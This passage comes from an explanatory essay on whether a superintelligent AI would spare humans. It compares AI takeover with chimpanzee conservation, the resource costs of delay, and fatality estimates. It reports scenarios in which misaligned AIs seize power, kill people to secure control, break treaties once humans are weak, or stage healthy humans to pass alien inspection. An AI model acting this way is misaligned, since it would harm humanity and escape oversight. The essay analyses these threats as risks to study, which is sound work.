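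The research ended in stages. In 2000 Congress passed a law to set up sanctuaries for chimpanzees that laboratories no longer needed. In 2011 the Institute of Medicine, which advised the US government on health, concluded that most biomedical research on chimpanzees was unnecessary, partly because scientists had developed other methods. The National Institutes of Health decided in 2013 to retire all but 50 of its research chimpanzees, and in 2015 to retire those 50. That year the US government also classed captive chimpanzees as endangered, which made it much harder for private laboratories to experiment on them.

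Chimpanzees were safer from laboratories once scientists no longer needed them, but that alone wouldn't have given them a decent retirement. Scientists who cared only about results would have had no reason to feed an animal they had finished with. Sanctuaries exist because enough people cared about what happened to the chimpanzees afterwards. In the inequality *G* > *H* + *O*, the chimpanzees' usefulness (*H*) had fallen to about zero, and direct care (*O*) was the main reason left for keeping them alive.

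### What the record supports

Musk is right that humans could have exterminated chimpanzees and haven't, but humanity never made a single decision to spare them, as his phrase "we've chosen not to do so" suggests. Some people passed laws, others ignored those laws, and most never thought about chimpanzees at all. The species has survived partly because some people protected it and partly because the rest hadn't yet reached all of its forests.

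Very few of those who harmed chimpanzees wanted to harm them for its own sake. The farmer who cleared a forest wanted a field, and the logging company wanted timber. This is crowding out in the sense used so far, and the deaths from snares and newly introduced diseases were also side effects. Hunters, however, kill chimpanzees deliberately, for their meat. Farmers who poison crop raiders also kill deliberately, to remove an obstacle. This last motive resembles the one Soares expects an AI to have if humans might build a rival to it.

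The record is also a fairly good test of the argument from curiosity, because chimpanzees are among the most interesting animals people have studied. Researchers have observed them at more than 200 places and identified more than 40 kinds of tool use that chimpanzees may learn from each other. Some western chimpanzees crack nuts with stone or wooden hammers, a tradition that young ones pick up from their companions. Wessling and colleagues point out that the western subspecies is one of the best studied and also the one at greatest risk of extinction.

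Musk could reply that the people who find chimpanzees fascinating are not the people who cut down their forests. A primatologist has little influence over a mining company, whereas a curious superintelligence would decide for itself which land to clear. This is a reasonable objection, and the scientists' interest has done some good, such as leading to an international agreement to conserve the nut-cracking chimpanzees. But in the medical laboratories, the people who were curious about chimpanzees had complete power over them, and still kept them in cages and infected them with viruses.

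Most organised protection came after chimpanzees had lost much of their habitat. Its organisers often cared about chimpanzees directly, though not all protection needs that motive. For instance, the International Finance Corporation requires companies whose projects may affect great apes to consult specialists. Good intentions from far away have also been less effective than guards on site. Wessling and colleagues say that awareness campaigns are easy to fund and very common in western chimpanzee conservation, but that there is still little evidence that they change behaviour in the long run.

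If an AI reduced humanity by the same proportion, about 1.8 to 3.7 billion of today's eight billion people would be left. Humans would survive, so the AI would have left room for them in the least demanding sense. But they would lose much of their habitat and all control over their future, and more than half of them would be gone before the AI's conservation work succeeded.

### Differences between the two cases

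An AI would differ from humans in several ways that could make it treat us better or worse than we have treated chimpanzees.

**Humans design the AI.** People can choose an AI's training and test the result before they give it any power, whereas the ancestors of gorillas had no say in what the human lineage would be like. This is the first move that Bostrom had in mind. Russell proposes using that move to build machines that are uncertain what their true objective is. Such a machine would have reason to ask people what they want and to let them correct it, because they might know something about the objective that it doesn't.

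This is the most hopeful difference, but it helps only if the designers succeed. Ngo thinks existing tools for shaping an AI's goals are inadequate because what humans want is complex. Designers could also make things worse by giving an AI an aim that nobody gave early humans, such as turning as much of Africa as possible into computers.

**Humans can speak, bargain and make laws.** Conservationists have to work out what chimpanzees need by watching them, whereas an AI could ask us. People can also make agreements with AIs while the AIs are still weak, and may have something to trade with them later. But our ability to speak wouldn't give an AI a reason to listen. Chimpanzees are legally protected in every country where they live, but the laws have saved them mainly where someone was willing and able to enforce them. Once humans could no longer enforce a law against an AI, the AI would obey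 it only if it had its own reasons to.

Language also makes humans more dangerous than chimpanzees, because it lets us organise a rebellion. An AI might therefore have more reason to control us tightly than we have to control chimpanzees.

**AIs learn from human writing.** Humans didn't learn their values from chimpanzees, but language models learn from text by people who think that people matter. Heylighen expects them to absorb many human values this way, which is a reason to hope that they will treat us better than we treated chimpanzees. However, an AI can learn what humans value without valuing it, just as a hunter may learn what chimpanzees want in order to find them. Human writing also contains many excuses for using less intelligent animals, and an AI that took them seriously might apply them to us.

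**Humans evolved with social emotions.** They depend on each other from birth, and they can feel sympathy when another creature has a face and a family. They probably extend to chimpanzees some of the feelings that evolved for dealing with other humans. This origin makes the feelings selective, and Wessling and colleagues cite experiments in which people gave more support to familiar or charismatic species. An AI without these feelings would lack one of the main reasons chimpanzees have any protection.

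But evolution also gave humans the appetites that led them to take the forests. Ngo attributes human success to a "relentless drive to survive and thrive" as well as to intelligence, and he admits that his predictions about AI goals may rely too much on the human example. An AI might lack both the drive and the sympathy. If Bostrom is right about instrumental convergence, it would still acquire a motive to take resources, but his thesis doesn't imply that it would also acquire sympathy.

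**Humans can't replace what forests provide.** People keep some forests partly because they need timber, clean water and rain, and nobody knows how to build a rainforest. The chimpanzees living there benefit even where nobody cares about them. A superintelligence that could manufacture everything it needed would not have this reason to keep the human world running.

On the other hand, humans do some of their damage because they are poor or lack good technology. A miner who could buy other meat cheaply would have less reason to eat a chimpanzee, and a farmer who could grow more on each field would need fewer fields. Better technology would make it easier for an AI to be kind, but also easier for it to take what it wanted. Better technology should therefore help humans if the AI cares about them, and may lead to their extinction if it doesn't.

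**An AI may need Earth less than humans need forests.** It could run computers in the asteroid belt, whereas farmers need land on Earth to grow cassava. But Benson-Tilsen and Soares argued that having resources elsewhere does not by itself stop an AI from taking Earth's too.

The timing is also less favourable to humans than it was to chimpanzees. Chimpanzees in Central Africa were protected by distance until loggers built roads to them. An AI would start out in the same places as people, so distance would not protect humans.

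### An AI that wanted to preserve nature

In If Anyone Builds It's *Won't AI want to keep us happy and healthy*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that things might turn out badly even if developers overcame these problems and built an AI with something like the human wish to preserve nature. They mainly expect an AI to have strange desires of its own and no such wish, but they also think that people misunderstand the human wish.

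Humans don't want to preserve every species equally. People campaign for pandas, while the giant earwig and the gastric-brooding frog die out with little notice. Many would be glad to eliminate the mosquitoes that carry malaria. Yudkowsky and Soares set aside cases in which humans sacrifice nature to get something else, because future technology might let people have both. They argue that our other values still affect which parts of nature we want to keep, and in what form.

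They give the example of the screwworm fly, whose larvae eat their way through living animals. With good enough technology, people could alter the fly so that its larvae caused no pain, or make other parasites lay their eggs in plants instead. Many people might consider that an improvement, but a fly that could understand the plan might see it as the end of its way of life.

An AI could have the same attitude to humans. If it found certain human states of mind as horrible as we find screwworms, it might breed people who couldn't feel lonely, or people without music. It would think of itself as a conservationist and might be proud of how well the new humans were doing. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that if people want an AI to let them flourish, they will probably have to make it care specifically about that.

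Chimpanzee conservation gives some support to the opposite view. Some conservationists now try to protect chimpanzees' traditions as well as their numbers. The 2020 action plan for the western subspecies made cultural diversity a target in its own right, and Wessling and colleagues want to conserve these cultures partly for their intrinsic value. None of these conservationists is trying to make chimpanzees behave better. Chimpanzees sometimes kill each other, and people who love them mostly don't intervene.

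That might only be because nobody can yet change chimpanzees safely. If someone invented a harmless treatment that stopped them from killing each other's infants, conservationists would probably disagree about whether to use it. An AI would face the same decision about humans from the start, because it would be able to change us. Its decision would depend on whether it valued our own choices. Humans have never had to decide how far to respect the choices of an animal that could explain those choices.

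### How much one case can prove

Carlsmith wrote in 2024 that the second species argument is "very far from airtight logic", though he likes it as a way of prompting intuitions. Humans are the only species known to have become so much more capable than all the others. Other apes, wolves and whales give more examples of how humans treat animals, but every example involves the same dominant species, with the same emotions and needs, so the examples are much better evidence about humans than about powerful minds in general.

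One case should change anyone's mind only slightly, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose Anna is 50% confident that a much more capable species will usually crowd out a less capable one. She thinks the chimpanzee record is twice as likely if that is true as if it is false, so her confidence rises to 67%. But she also thinks there is only a one in five chance that an AI would resemble a dominant species closely enough for the record to apply. Her confidence that an AI would crowd out humans therefore rises from 50% to only about 53%. Someone who found the same record equally reassuring would lower their confidence by the same small amount.

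The choice of animal also affects the answer. Musk picked chimpanzees, which are close relatives of humans and popular with the public. If a superintelligence were as far beyond us as he expects, with a million times more machine intelligence than human intelligence, it might see us more as we see earwigs. It might also be interested in us because we made it, whereas chimpanzees did not make humans.

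This weakens the case about how an AI would treat humans more than the case that humans would depend on it. The claim that a much more capable agent could decide what happens to a less capable one doesn't require the two to have similar emotions. Ngo borrows an example from Russell to explain why people should take this possibility seriously even when they are unsure about it. If a message from space announced that aliens would arrive within a century, people would have good reason to prepare, even though the message might be false and the aliens might be friendly.

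One case is also enough to refute a claim about what always happens. Chimpanzees are still alive, so a more capable species doesn't always exterminate a less capable one. Being interesting doesn't always protect a species either, since most western chimpanzees disappeared while people were studying how they crack nuts.

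## What it would cost an AI to leave humans room, and what might pay for it

Governments have mostly protected chimpanzees on land that few people wanted for anything else. If an AI treated humans the same way, their prospects would depend on how much it lost by leaving them alone. Musk thinks it would lose very few robots or solar cells. Whether he is right depends on how much sunlight humans need and how much time the AI would lose by being careful with them.

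### Sunlight, bodies and delay

A Dyson swarm would capture all of the Sun's light unless its builder left a gap for Earth. Earth receives only about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of that light, less than half a billionth. Yudkowsky, in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, compares leaving the gap to asking Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods billionaire, for $77 of his $170 billion.

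That gap would let in about 170,000 terawatts, more than 8,000 times what civilisation now uses. At 100 watts each, eight billion human bodies run on 800 gigawatts, about a 200,000th of the sunlight that reaches Earth. Growing their food takes more power, but even at 40,000 watts of light per person, as on the tennis-court plot, feeding everyone would take less than a trillionth of the Sun's output.

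The AI would lose much more by slowing down. In the comments on *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano argues that the by-products of very rapid industry, which could ruin the climate, are a more plausible danger to humans than a Dyson swarm. He guesses that keeping Earth livable would delay the AI by closer to a month than a year. He adds that people who expect AI to advance extremely fast should think of the delay as hours or days.

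Delay matters because the universe is expanding. Beyond a certain distance, galaxies recede so fast that nothing sent from Earth today could ever reach them, and more galaxies pass that limit every year. In *The Edges of Our Universe*, Ord (2021) uses the term *affectable universe* for the part that people can still influence. Its roughly 20 billion galaxies, with at least 10²¹ stars, make up the *cosmic endowment*, all the matter and energy that a civilisation starting from Earth could ever reach.

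The limit is now about 16.5 billion light years away. A ship travelling at almost the speed of light that leaves a year late can reach one light year less far, so the radius of the reachable region shrinks by one part in 16.5 billion. Volume depends on the cube of the radius, so the share of the volume lost is about three times as large:

3 × 1/16,500,000,000 ≈ 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁰

A year's delay therefore means losing about one part in 5.5 billion, or three to four galaxies, and a month's delay means losing one part in 66 billion, or about a third of a galaxy.

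These shares are tiny only because the total is so large. A third of a galaxy is still about 15 billion stars, and the AI loses more than 5,000 stars for each second of delay. It loses less than half a billionth of one star by leaving the gap in the Dyson swarm, so almost all of its loss from sparing humans comes from delay.

The AI might also want to burn Earth's plants and animals for fuel. Soares recalls, from a calculation he hadn't checked for years, that a square metre of living things yields about ten times as much energy as a day's sunlight on the same area. A finished Dyson swarm would take less than a thousandth of a second to collect as much energy as the whole biosphere contains, so the fuel would be worth burning only at the beginning, if it helped the AI expand sooner.

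In Redwood Research's 2025 *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt compares three ways of keeping people alive. The third is to keep them only as *uploads*, digital copies of their brains that run on computers.

| What the AI keeps | Main cost to the AI | Share of its eventual resources |
|---|---|---|
| Earth and its environment | Holding back industry on Earth, probably for less than a year | Probably less than a billionth |
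| People in shelters | Building shelters and moving everyone in, probably in less than a month | Less than for preserving Earth |
| People as uploads | Scanning everyone's brain | Perhaps a trillionth or less |

By the arithmetic above, a billionth corresponds to a delay of five and a half years and a trillionth to about two days, so the estimates in the table leave a wide margin.

The options that require the AI to give up less are much worse for people. If it put everyone in shelters, it could then boil the oceans. If it uploaded people without asking, many of them would consider that killing them. But once the AI has accepted the delay, it has little reason to withhold resources from humans. It would lose less by giving them several thousand stars than by waiting another second.

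### Whether an AI would pay a tiny cost

Yudkowsky wrote about Arnault to answer people who think superintelligences will leave Earth alone because the solar system is so big. He replies that Arnault's fortune doesn't explain why he would give anyone $77. Arnault might spend $77 on an expensive cookie, but only because he wanted it. Likewise, an AI would have no reason to leave a gap in its swarm unless it cared about something on Earth that needed sunlight. The region model of Benson-Tilsen and Soares leads to the same conclusion.

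Christiano mostly accepts this point about a completely indifferent AI. But he estimates that killing humans would increase an AI's resources by only one part in a billion to one part in a trillion, so even a very slight wish for humans to survive, or to die, would matter more than that gain. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and Christiano thinks most societies would pay far more than that to protect the environment, help aliens, or show respect to gods they were fairly sure didn't exist.

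Yudkowsky and Christiano agree that *G* is small and positive in the inequality *G* > *H* + *O*. Yudkowsky considers an AI for which *H* and *O* are zero. Christiano doubts that many AIs would be like that, so they mostly disagree about how often a powerful AI would care about humans at all.

He thinks preferences form in a messy way, so there are many ways an AI could come to care slightly about the civilisation that made it. Humans are the only example so far of highly intelligent minds, and in another exchange with Soares he estimated that they would spend more than a millionth of their resources on protecting weaker creatures. Humans evolved without anyone trying to make them kind, whereas an AI's developers train it on human writing and reward it for at least appearing kind.

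Yudkowsky offers a calculation against this. If Arnault gave his money away at random, $77 at a time, he would run out after about two billion gifts. There are many more possible uses for $77 than that, so any particular cause would probably get nothing. This is a good argument against hoping that an AI would spare humans by accident, but humans aren't a random cause to an AI that they built and trained and that has read their writing. Christiano's single example is also weak evidence, because an AI wouldn't share the social origins of human kindness.

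Yudkowsky argues against counting on AIs that are easily satisfied and never try to capture all the sunlight. If an AI escaped into the woods with a small solar panel and bothered nobody, he says, its makers would consider it a failure and build another. Companies want AIs that can cure cancer, and he expects an AI persistent enough to do that to be persistent about other things too. Even if most AIs were content with little, one that wasn't could take the rest of the sunlight.

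### What slight care would buy

An AI might care slightly about humans in two ways, and Christiano's argument works much better for the first. The AI might set aside a small share of its resources for humans, as a family might give 1% of its income to charity. Even a trillionth of the cosmic endowment is about a billion stars, so humans would do very well. Or the AI might value each human life at a fixed amount of resources, in which case the amount it would give up for humans wouldn't grow with its wealth.

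A reader of Greenblatt's notes gave an example of the second kind. The AI counts each human death as a loss of 1 unit and each star it can use for its own ends as a gain of 1,000. Killing eight billion people is then as bad to it as losing eight million stars, so it wouldn't kill them to gain one solar system. But a month's delay would lose it 15 billion stars, so it would wait less than half an hour to spare humanity. To wait a month, it would have to value each person as much as about two stars.

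Sparing humans takes only a tiny share of the universe, but whether an AI would do it also depends on how it values the resources it gives up. Very slight care for humans is enough if the AI measures its loss as a share of the universe, or if each extra galaxy is worth less to it than the last. If every star counts equally, the AI has to value humans a great deal by any ordinary standard.

Yudkowsky and Soares also object, in "Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?" from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that an AI with a few humanlike values is different from one with all human values at a low weight. They imagine an AI with every human value except the wish for novelty. It might repeat the same "best" day for ever, even though humans had almost succeeded in giving it their values.

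Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that an AI's different preferences would stay separate. Suppose it had a million preferences, and one of them was for free people to get what they want. It might grant any wish within a fixed energy budget, until somebody wished for the end of humanity. It might count every animal as a person and build a paradise for nematodes, tiny worms that outnumber all other animals. Or it might upload everyone to save matter and then leave them alone, and the first person to master the simulated world could rule it forever. They offer these as examples of the many ways an AI could care slightly about people, not as predictions.

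Christiano had answered a similar argument from Soares. He said that when ordinary people want to help a creature and it regards their plan as being as bad as murder, they notice its objection and try something else. An AI could do the same by asking people what they want, without first working out a complete theory of human values. Soares still thought people's preferences were inconsistent enough that an AI could lead them, through a series of steps they agreed to, to an outcome they would have hated at the start. But the discussion led him to think an AI was somewhat more likely to keep humans and alter them than to kill them.

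Christiano's reply is fairly convincing for survival alone, since "don't kill us" is one of the easiest human wishes to understand. But it assumes the AI cares specifically about the people who already exist. An AI that cared about minds in general might think it could do more good by making a trillion happy new ones.

### When a low cost does not save anyone

Even an AI that cared about existing people might lose a lot by leaving them room if it was impatient. Suppose it values everything 5% less for each year it has to wait. It would then lose about one part in 240 of everything it wants by waiting a month, more than 250 million times what a patient AI would lose. It would also place almost no value on galaxies it couldn't reach for millions of years, so Earth would make up a large part of what it cared about. But Greenblatt points out that an impatient AI gains less from a slow takeover,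 so it may be more willing to make a deal with humans beforehand.

Rivalry can have the same effect as impatience. Sandberg (2018) finds in *Space races* that when two groups race to settle the universe and each can see what the other is doing, the group with more resources shuts the other out completely. Groups also do better if they expand slowly nearby at first, to gather the resources for fast travel later. An AI that held back on Earth during that early stage might therefore lose everything to one that didn't. If a month's delay cut its chance of winning from 50% to 49%, its expected loss would be 1% of everything, hundreds of millions of times more than without a rival.

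Christiano thinks conflict between AIs is the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. Soares expects one AI to gain a decisive advantage before a long struggle over resources could take place. If the AIs were evenly matched, they could still agree to spare Earth, since neither would fall behind by doing so. But each would have to trust the other to keep the agreement while nobody was sure who was ahead.

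Killing people might also help an AI take power. Greenblatt mentions that it might start a pandemic, or kill people afterwards because its hold on power was still weak. Several rogue AIs might try to take power, and the failed attempts could also kill many people. In such a struggle, an AI that gave human welfare one part in a billion of its concern would kill people even if that raised its chance of success by only one part in a million. It could also have reason to limit the killing, such as keeping human allies while it still needed them.

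Finally, the AI might never get round to sparing anyone. Greenblatt observes that people and organisations are very bad at pursuing tiny goals unrelated to their other work, even when those goals take few resources. A company whose managers would all pay a dollar to save a rare beetle may still build on the beetle's habitat, because nobody's job includes thinking about it. He considers such neglect plausible but unlikely in an AI.

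### Estimates of how many people would die

Combining these possibilities, Greenblatt expects about 50% of the people alive at the time to die if misaligned AIs (AIs whose aims seriously conflict with what their developers intended) seize effectively all power. He puts the chance of extinction in that case at about 25%. He counts people as dead if an AI changes them beyond recognition without their consent, or uploads them when they wouldn't accept it on reflection.

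He begins with industrial expansion, which would kill everyone if nothing gave the AIs a reason to prevent it. He thinks there is an 85% chance that the AIs would have at least a slight motive to keep humans alive, either because they cared or because someone else would reward them for it. He gives a 20% chance that a slight motive wouldn't be enough, for reasons such as impatience and rivalry. That leaves people safe from industrial expansion in

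0.85 × 0.80 = 68%

of cases, which he rounds to 70%. He then raises the figure to about 75%, because some AIs might care a lot about humans and others might not want to expand quickly. He gets the rest of his estimate by adding other causes of death.

| Cause | Chance of extinction | Other deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% | In another 10% of cases, a large fraction of people die |
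| AIs that want to kill people or change them drastically | 4% | In another 4% of cases, many people die |
| The takeover itself | 5%, if expansion doesn't cause extinction | About 25% of people die on average, on the same condition |

The chances of extinction add up to a little under 25%. In the remaining 75% of cases, he expects about 35% of people to die, which adds 26 percentage points and brings the expected share of people who die to about half.

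John Clark Levin, replying to Greenblatt, thinks it much less likely that an AI would kill a large part of humanity and spare the rest. People who saw the oceans about to boil would fight, so the AI would either lose or have a reason to exterminate them. He compares this with airliner accidents. Most kill nobody, and about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board, because only a narrow range of impacts kills some passengers and spares others. He also argues that hospitals, power grids and armies keep deaths down until they fail, and then deaths rise very quickly.

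Levin gives a 29% chance that AI kills everyone or leaves only a tiny remnant in something like a zoo, an 8% chance that it kills between 1% and 99% of people, and a 63% chance that it kills fewer than 1%. Unlike Greenblatt's figures, these include futures in which no AI takes over. He calculates that, *given* a takeover, about 89% of people would die. One can get the same number by treating the first two groups as the takeovers and assuming that half of humanity dies on average in the second:

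(29 + 4) / (29 + 8) = 89%

The two men have read much the same arguments, and neither has any data on AI takeovers. Greenblatt calls his own notes "pretty low-effort" and very speculative. His result depends heavily on the 85% chance he gives to a slight motive. The reader who proposed the figure of 1 unit per death put that chance at no more than 10–15%. Using 15% lowers people's chance of escaping industrial expansion in the first calculation from 68% to 12%. These percentages help show where people disagree, but they are judgements, and averaging them wouldn't produce a measurement.

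### What humans could sell

An AI that doesn't care about humans might still keep them if they had something to offer in exchange. People who expect this often appeal to *comparative advantage*, an idea from the nineteenth-century economist David Ricardo. He showed that two countries can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at producing everything. Yudkowsky illustrates this with two imaginary countries:

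| | Time to make 10 hotdogs | Time to make 15 buns |
|---|---|---|
| Freedonia | 6 hours | 4 hours |
| Sylvania | 10 hours | 10 hours |

Each country wants 30 hotdogs and 30 buns. Working alone, Freedonia needs 26 hours and Sylvania needs 50. But Freedonia gives up 22.5 buns for every 10 hotdogs it makes, while Sylvania gives up only 15. Sylvania should therefore concentrate on hotdogs. It makes 45 in 45 hours and trades 15 of them to Freedonia for 30 buns. Freedonia makes 60 buns and 15 hotdogs in 25 hours. Both countries end up with what they wanted, and Freedonia saves one hour and Sylvania five.

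The calculation compares trading with not trading, and leaves out theft. If Freedonia could save ten hours by seizing Sylvania's fields and building automatic bakeries on them, it would gain more than it would by trading. Yudkowsky's historical example is the arrival of Europeans in the Americas. They could have gained from peaceful trade, but they could often gain more by taking the land.

Ricardo also assumed that the workers would stay alive. Suppose an AI's machines can do a day of human work with one kilowatt-hour of electricity. The AI will then pay a person no more than one kilowatt-hour for that work, since otherwise it would use a machine. But a human body burns 2.4 kilowatt-hours a day. Even if someone could turn electricity into food without any loss, the person's wages would buy less than half of what they needed, so they would starve despite having a comparative advantage in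 something.

They couldn't live by farming if they had to rent the land. Solar panels on the tennis-court plot would produce 192 kilowatt-hours a day, so the AI could outbid anyone who wanted to grow food there. But people who owned the plot could lease it to the AI and live very well on the rent. Once machines can do all the work cheaply, people's income depends on what they own, and therefore on whether the AI respects their ownership.

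Yudkowsky and Soares argue that human labour would soon add nothing (*Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*). At chess, a human working with an AI plays better than a human alone but worse than the AI alone. Doctors who combine their own judgement with an AI's often diagnose less accurately than the AI alone.

### Horses and ants

Horses have already gone through something like this. Soares points out that their numbers fell sharply after people invented the car. A horse could still pull a cart, but its work was often worth less than its hay. Most horses alive today are here because some people like horses.

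Humans start with all the property and all the governments, whereas horses never owned their pastures and couldn't go to court or vote. Humans could use that position to secure an income before their labour loses its value. It would be a great advantage if AIs obeyed human law, but would help much less after an AI takeover.

Katja Grace of AI Impacts thinks that people have misunderstood why humans don't trade with ants when they conclude that a superintelligence wouldn't trade with humans either. In *We Don't Trade With Ants*, Grace (2023) argues that ants could do a great deal of work that people would gladly pay for, such as cleaning inside pipes, repairing small cracks and chasing other insects off crops.

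She estimates that a colony of a million ants eats about two kilograms of food a day, which would cost around $3 as sugar. She allows $5 to give the ants a reason to stop foraging. Meat ants take weeks to strip a carcass, from which she estimates that a colony carries away about 70 grams of meat a day. That is more than the crumbs she expects on the floor of a small cafeteria, so the ants could clean it for $5 a day, while a human cleaner costs about $35 an hour.

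People don't hire ants, because they can't tell ants what to do, and ants may not be able to remember an agreement for five minutes. Even a very simple deal would benefit both sides. If people could tell ants to leave the house in return for a plate of honey in the garden, people wouldn't have to poison them.

An AI could talk to people, so it wouldn't face the communication barrier that people face with ants. But Grace admits that humans would be worse off than ants in one way, because ants can do things that people can't, whereas a sufficiently advanced AI could eventually do everything humans can. She still expects humans to keep some niche uses for a while, since an AI could become very powerful before it was better than humans at every task.

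Communication isn't enough for trade, either. People communicate with dogs well enough to herd sheep with them, and dogs understand rewards, but people decide how many dogs to breed and what they will be like. Grace's simplest deal, in which the weaker party agrees to get out of the way, is probably the one an AI would keep offering humans longest, but it is worth something to humans only if they have somewhere to go.

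### Negotiated settlements

Humans could also offer not to fight. Wars destroy things, so two sides that agree on who would win are usually both better off settling in advance. Some people who favour rapid AI development expect a misaligned AI to negotiate for this reason.

Suppose everything humans control is worth 100 units to an AI. If the AI fought for all of it, it would have a 98% chance of winning and would suffer 5 units of damage. Fighting is then worth 98 − 5 = 93 units to the AI, so it would prefer any treaty that left humans less than 7 units. Humans would expect to lose nearly everything in a war, so they should accept such a treaty.

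But the AI keeps getting stronger. A few years later, it might have a 99.9% chance of winning and expect only 0.1 units of damage. Fighting would then be worth 99.8 units, and the AI would gain by breaking any treaty that left humans more than 0.2. If humans need 4 units to feed themselves, they could survive under the first treaty but not on 0.2 units. The first treaty would last only if the AI had some reason to keep it after humans could no longer punish a violation.

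Humans might try to build a punishment into the treaty, such as a device that would destroy valuable resources if the AI attacked. The device would have to keep endangering something the AI couldn't easily replace, even as the AI gained territory and got better at disabling devices. Humanity also can't sign and keep an agreement as a single party. Some people would probably try to sabotage any settlement, and the AI might hold everyone responsible.

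Humans would have the most bargaining power early on, when meeting their demands would also take the largest share of the AI's resources. Eight billion people living as densely as people do in Bangladesh would occupy about 4% of the world's land, and farms now take up about a third. That much land would be trivial for an AI that owns a galaxy, but not for one that is still confined to Earth and wants to build factories quickly.

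### Restraint for the sake of other civilisations

An AI that expects to meet other civilisations in space might spare humans, the species that created it, as evidence that it keeps agreements and tolerates weaker neighbours. It might also keep humans alive in the hope of finding aliens who would pay it for doing so. Soares considers it plausible that an AI would record people's brain states and sell them to aliens, but he doubts that this is what people hope for when they ask whether an AI would leave them alone.

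Greenblatt thinks the rewards could also come from beings the AI would never meet. In *acausal trade*, two agents that can't communicate each do something the other wants, because each predicts the other is reasoning the same way. Christiano describes a related possibility, in which a civilisation that had built friendly AI could run simulations where an AI wrongly believes it has defeated its makers, and give it real resources if it treats them kindly. An AI that had actually won couldn't be sure it wasn't in one of these simulations.

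Suppose it gives this a one in a million chance, and expects the reward for kindness to be a ten-thousandth of a universe. Its expected gain from sparing humans is then

1/1,000,000 × 1/10,000 = 10⁻¹⁰

of a universe, almost seven times what it would lose by waiting a month. So even an AI with no feelings for humans might spare them as a form of insurance. But the result depends entirely on two invented numbers. If the AI thought it equally likely that the simulators were looking for ruthlessness, the two possibilities would cancel out. Soares regards the related idea of cooperating with distant agents because they reason alike as "mumbojumbo".

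The reader who doubted Greenblatt's 85% gave only a 1% chance that humans would be saved by trade with people in other branches of the universe where AI turned out well. He thought there would be too few such branches to offer much. He gave a 5–10% chance that aliens would save humans, but they would have to care about *these* humans and not accept a trillion happy beings elsewhere as a substitute.

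Sparing humans would take so little from an AI that it would also be less impressive. A ruthless AI could easily give up one part in 66 billion for the sake of its reputation, so an alien who knew how small the sacrifice was wouldn't learn much from it. The AI would make a better impression by giving humans a large share of its territory. Aliens might also find it hard to check, from many light years away, how an unfamiliar species was doing. An AI that only wanted to pass an inspection could keep a few thousand healthy people where visitors would see them.

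## The difference between surviving and flourishing

If an AI kept a few thousand healthy people to show to alien inspectors, the human species would survive. Whether those people were flourishing would depend on what makes a life good for the person who lives it, and philosophers have three main kinds of answer. *Hedonists* think a life is good if it contains a lot of pleasure and little suffering. *Desire theorists* think it is good if the person gets what they want. Others believe in an *objective list* of things that are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them. Most versions include freedom, friendship, knowledge and achievement.

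The three accounts usually agree, since people tend to want friends and to enjoy having them. They disagree about someone who is happily mistaken, such as a man delighted with his marriage to a woman who secretly despises him. A hedonist has to say his life is as good as it would be if she loved him. A desire theorist can say that he wanted to be loved and isn't. An objective list theorist can say that he lacks a loving relationship, and would lack it even if he stopped caring about it. A superintelligence could keep millions of people happily mistaken, and whether they would be flourishing depends on which account is right.

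### Reserves, laboratories and the Culture

The table shows how people might fare on each account if an AI kept them in one of four ways.

| How the AI keeps people | Pleasure | Satisfied desires | List of goods |
|---|---|---|---|
| In a well-run reserve | Good | Good for those who don't want to leave | Friendship, but limited freedom |
| As a laboratory colony | Good until an experiment requires otherwise | Bad for anyone who objects to being studied | Little freedom, and perhaps false beliefs about their own lives |
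| As people it has bred for traits it likes | As good as the AI cares to make it | Very good if the AI also bred the desires | Depends on which abilities it bred out |
| As citizens of Iain Banks's Culture | Very good | Good, except for those who want to be needed | Freedom and friendship, but doubtful achievement |

The reserve would be a better-guarded version of the protected zones for chimpanzees. People born there might never wish to leave, perhaps because nobody had told them about anywhere else. Desire theorists often deal with such cases by counting what people *would* want if they knew the facts. By that standard, the AI would have to tell the inhabitants about the rest of the universe and let them go if they asked.

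A laboratory colony of humans could be just as comfortable, like the colonies of contented rats that scientists have sometimes built. But even a hedonist should worry about the people in it, because their comfort would last only as long as the AI was studying comfortable people.

The hardest case is people bred for traits the AI likes. Dog breeders selected for flat faces, and many pugs now struggle to breathe. They also selected for friendliness, which Labradors seem to enjoy. Breeding for someone else's taste can produce good lives, but only by luck if the breeder doesn't care how the animal feels. A more careful AI could breed people who loved the lives it had planned for them. Hedonists and desire theorists would have to call those lives excellent, even if people today would hate the idea of such descendants. Objective list theorists could object if the new people couldn't make friends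 or understand their situation, but someone still has to decide what goes on the list.

In the Culture novels, Musk's model for a good future, people live for centuries, don't have to work, and can take almost any drug or change their bodies as they please. Mowshowitz finds the Culture pretty dystopian, even by Musk's own standards. He points out that its humans reliably end their own lives after a time and that, with rare exceptions, nothing they do matters. He also doubts the society would be stable.

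The complaint about suicides is weaker than the one about irrelevance, since someone who chooses to die after several centuries may have had a very good life. People can still achieve things that machines do better, as they do in chess and marathons. But saving a patient is a different achievement for a surgeon if an available machine would have done it more safely. People in the Culture can enjoy doing something difficult, but they rarely have the satisfaction of being needed.

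Banks also made most of the machines that run this society fond of humans. The Culture therefore illustrates what AIs that care directly about humans might provide, but it gives no reason to expect an AI to care about them.

### More chickens, worse lives

Chickens are among the most successful birds in history if survival is the only measure. More than 20 billion are alive today, about three for every person.

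Farmers keep chickens for eggs and meat, and Yudkowsky and Soares describe the results in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Factory farms put hens in very unpleasant conditions because that was the cheapest way to get the most eggs. Breeders produced hens that lay faster and meat birds that grow faster, and some modern chickens have such huge breasts that they can't walk.

A farmer with no wish to hurt hens can still end up keeping them in misery. Suppose a shed holds 1,000 hens in comfort and each lays 300 eggs a year, for a total of 300,000. If the farmer puts in 2,000 hens, the crowding might cut each hen's output to 250 eggs, but the shed would produce 500,000. The farmer has a reason to relieve the hens' misery only if crowding lowers the shed's total output.

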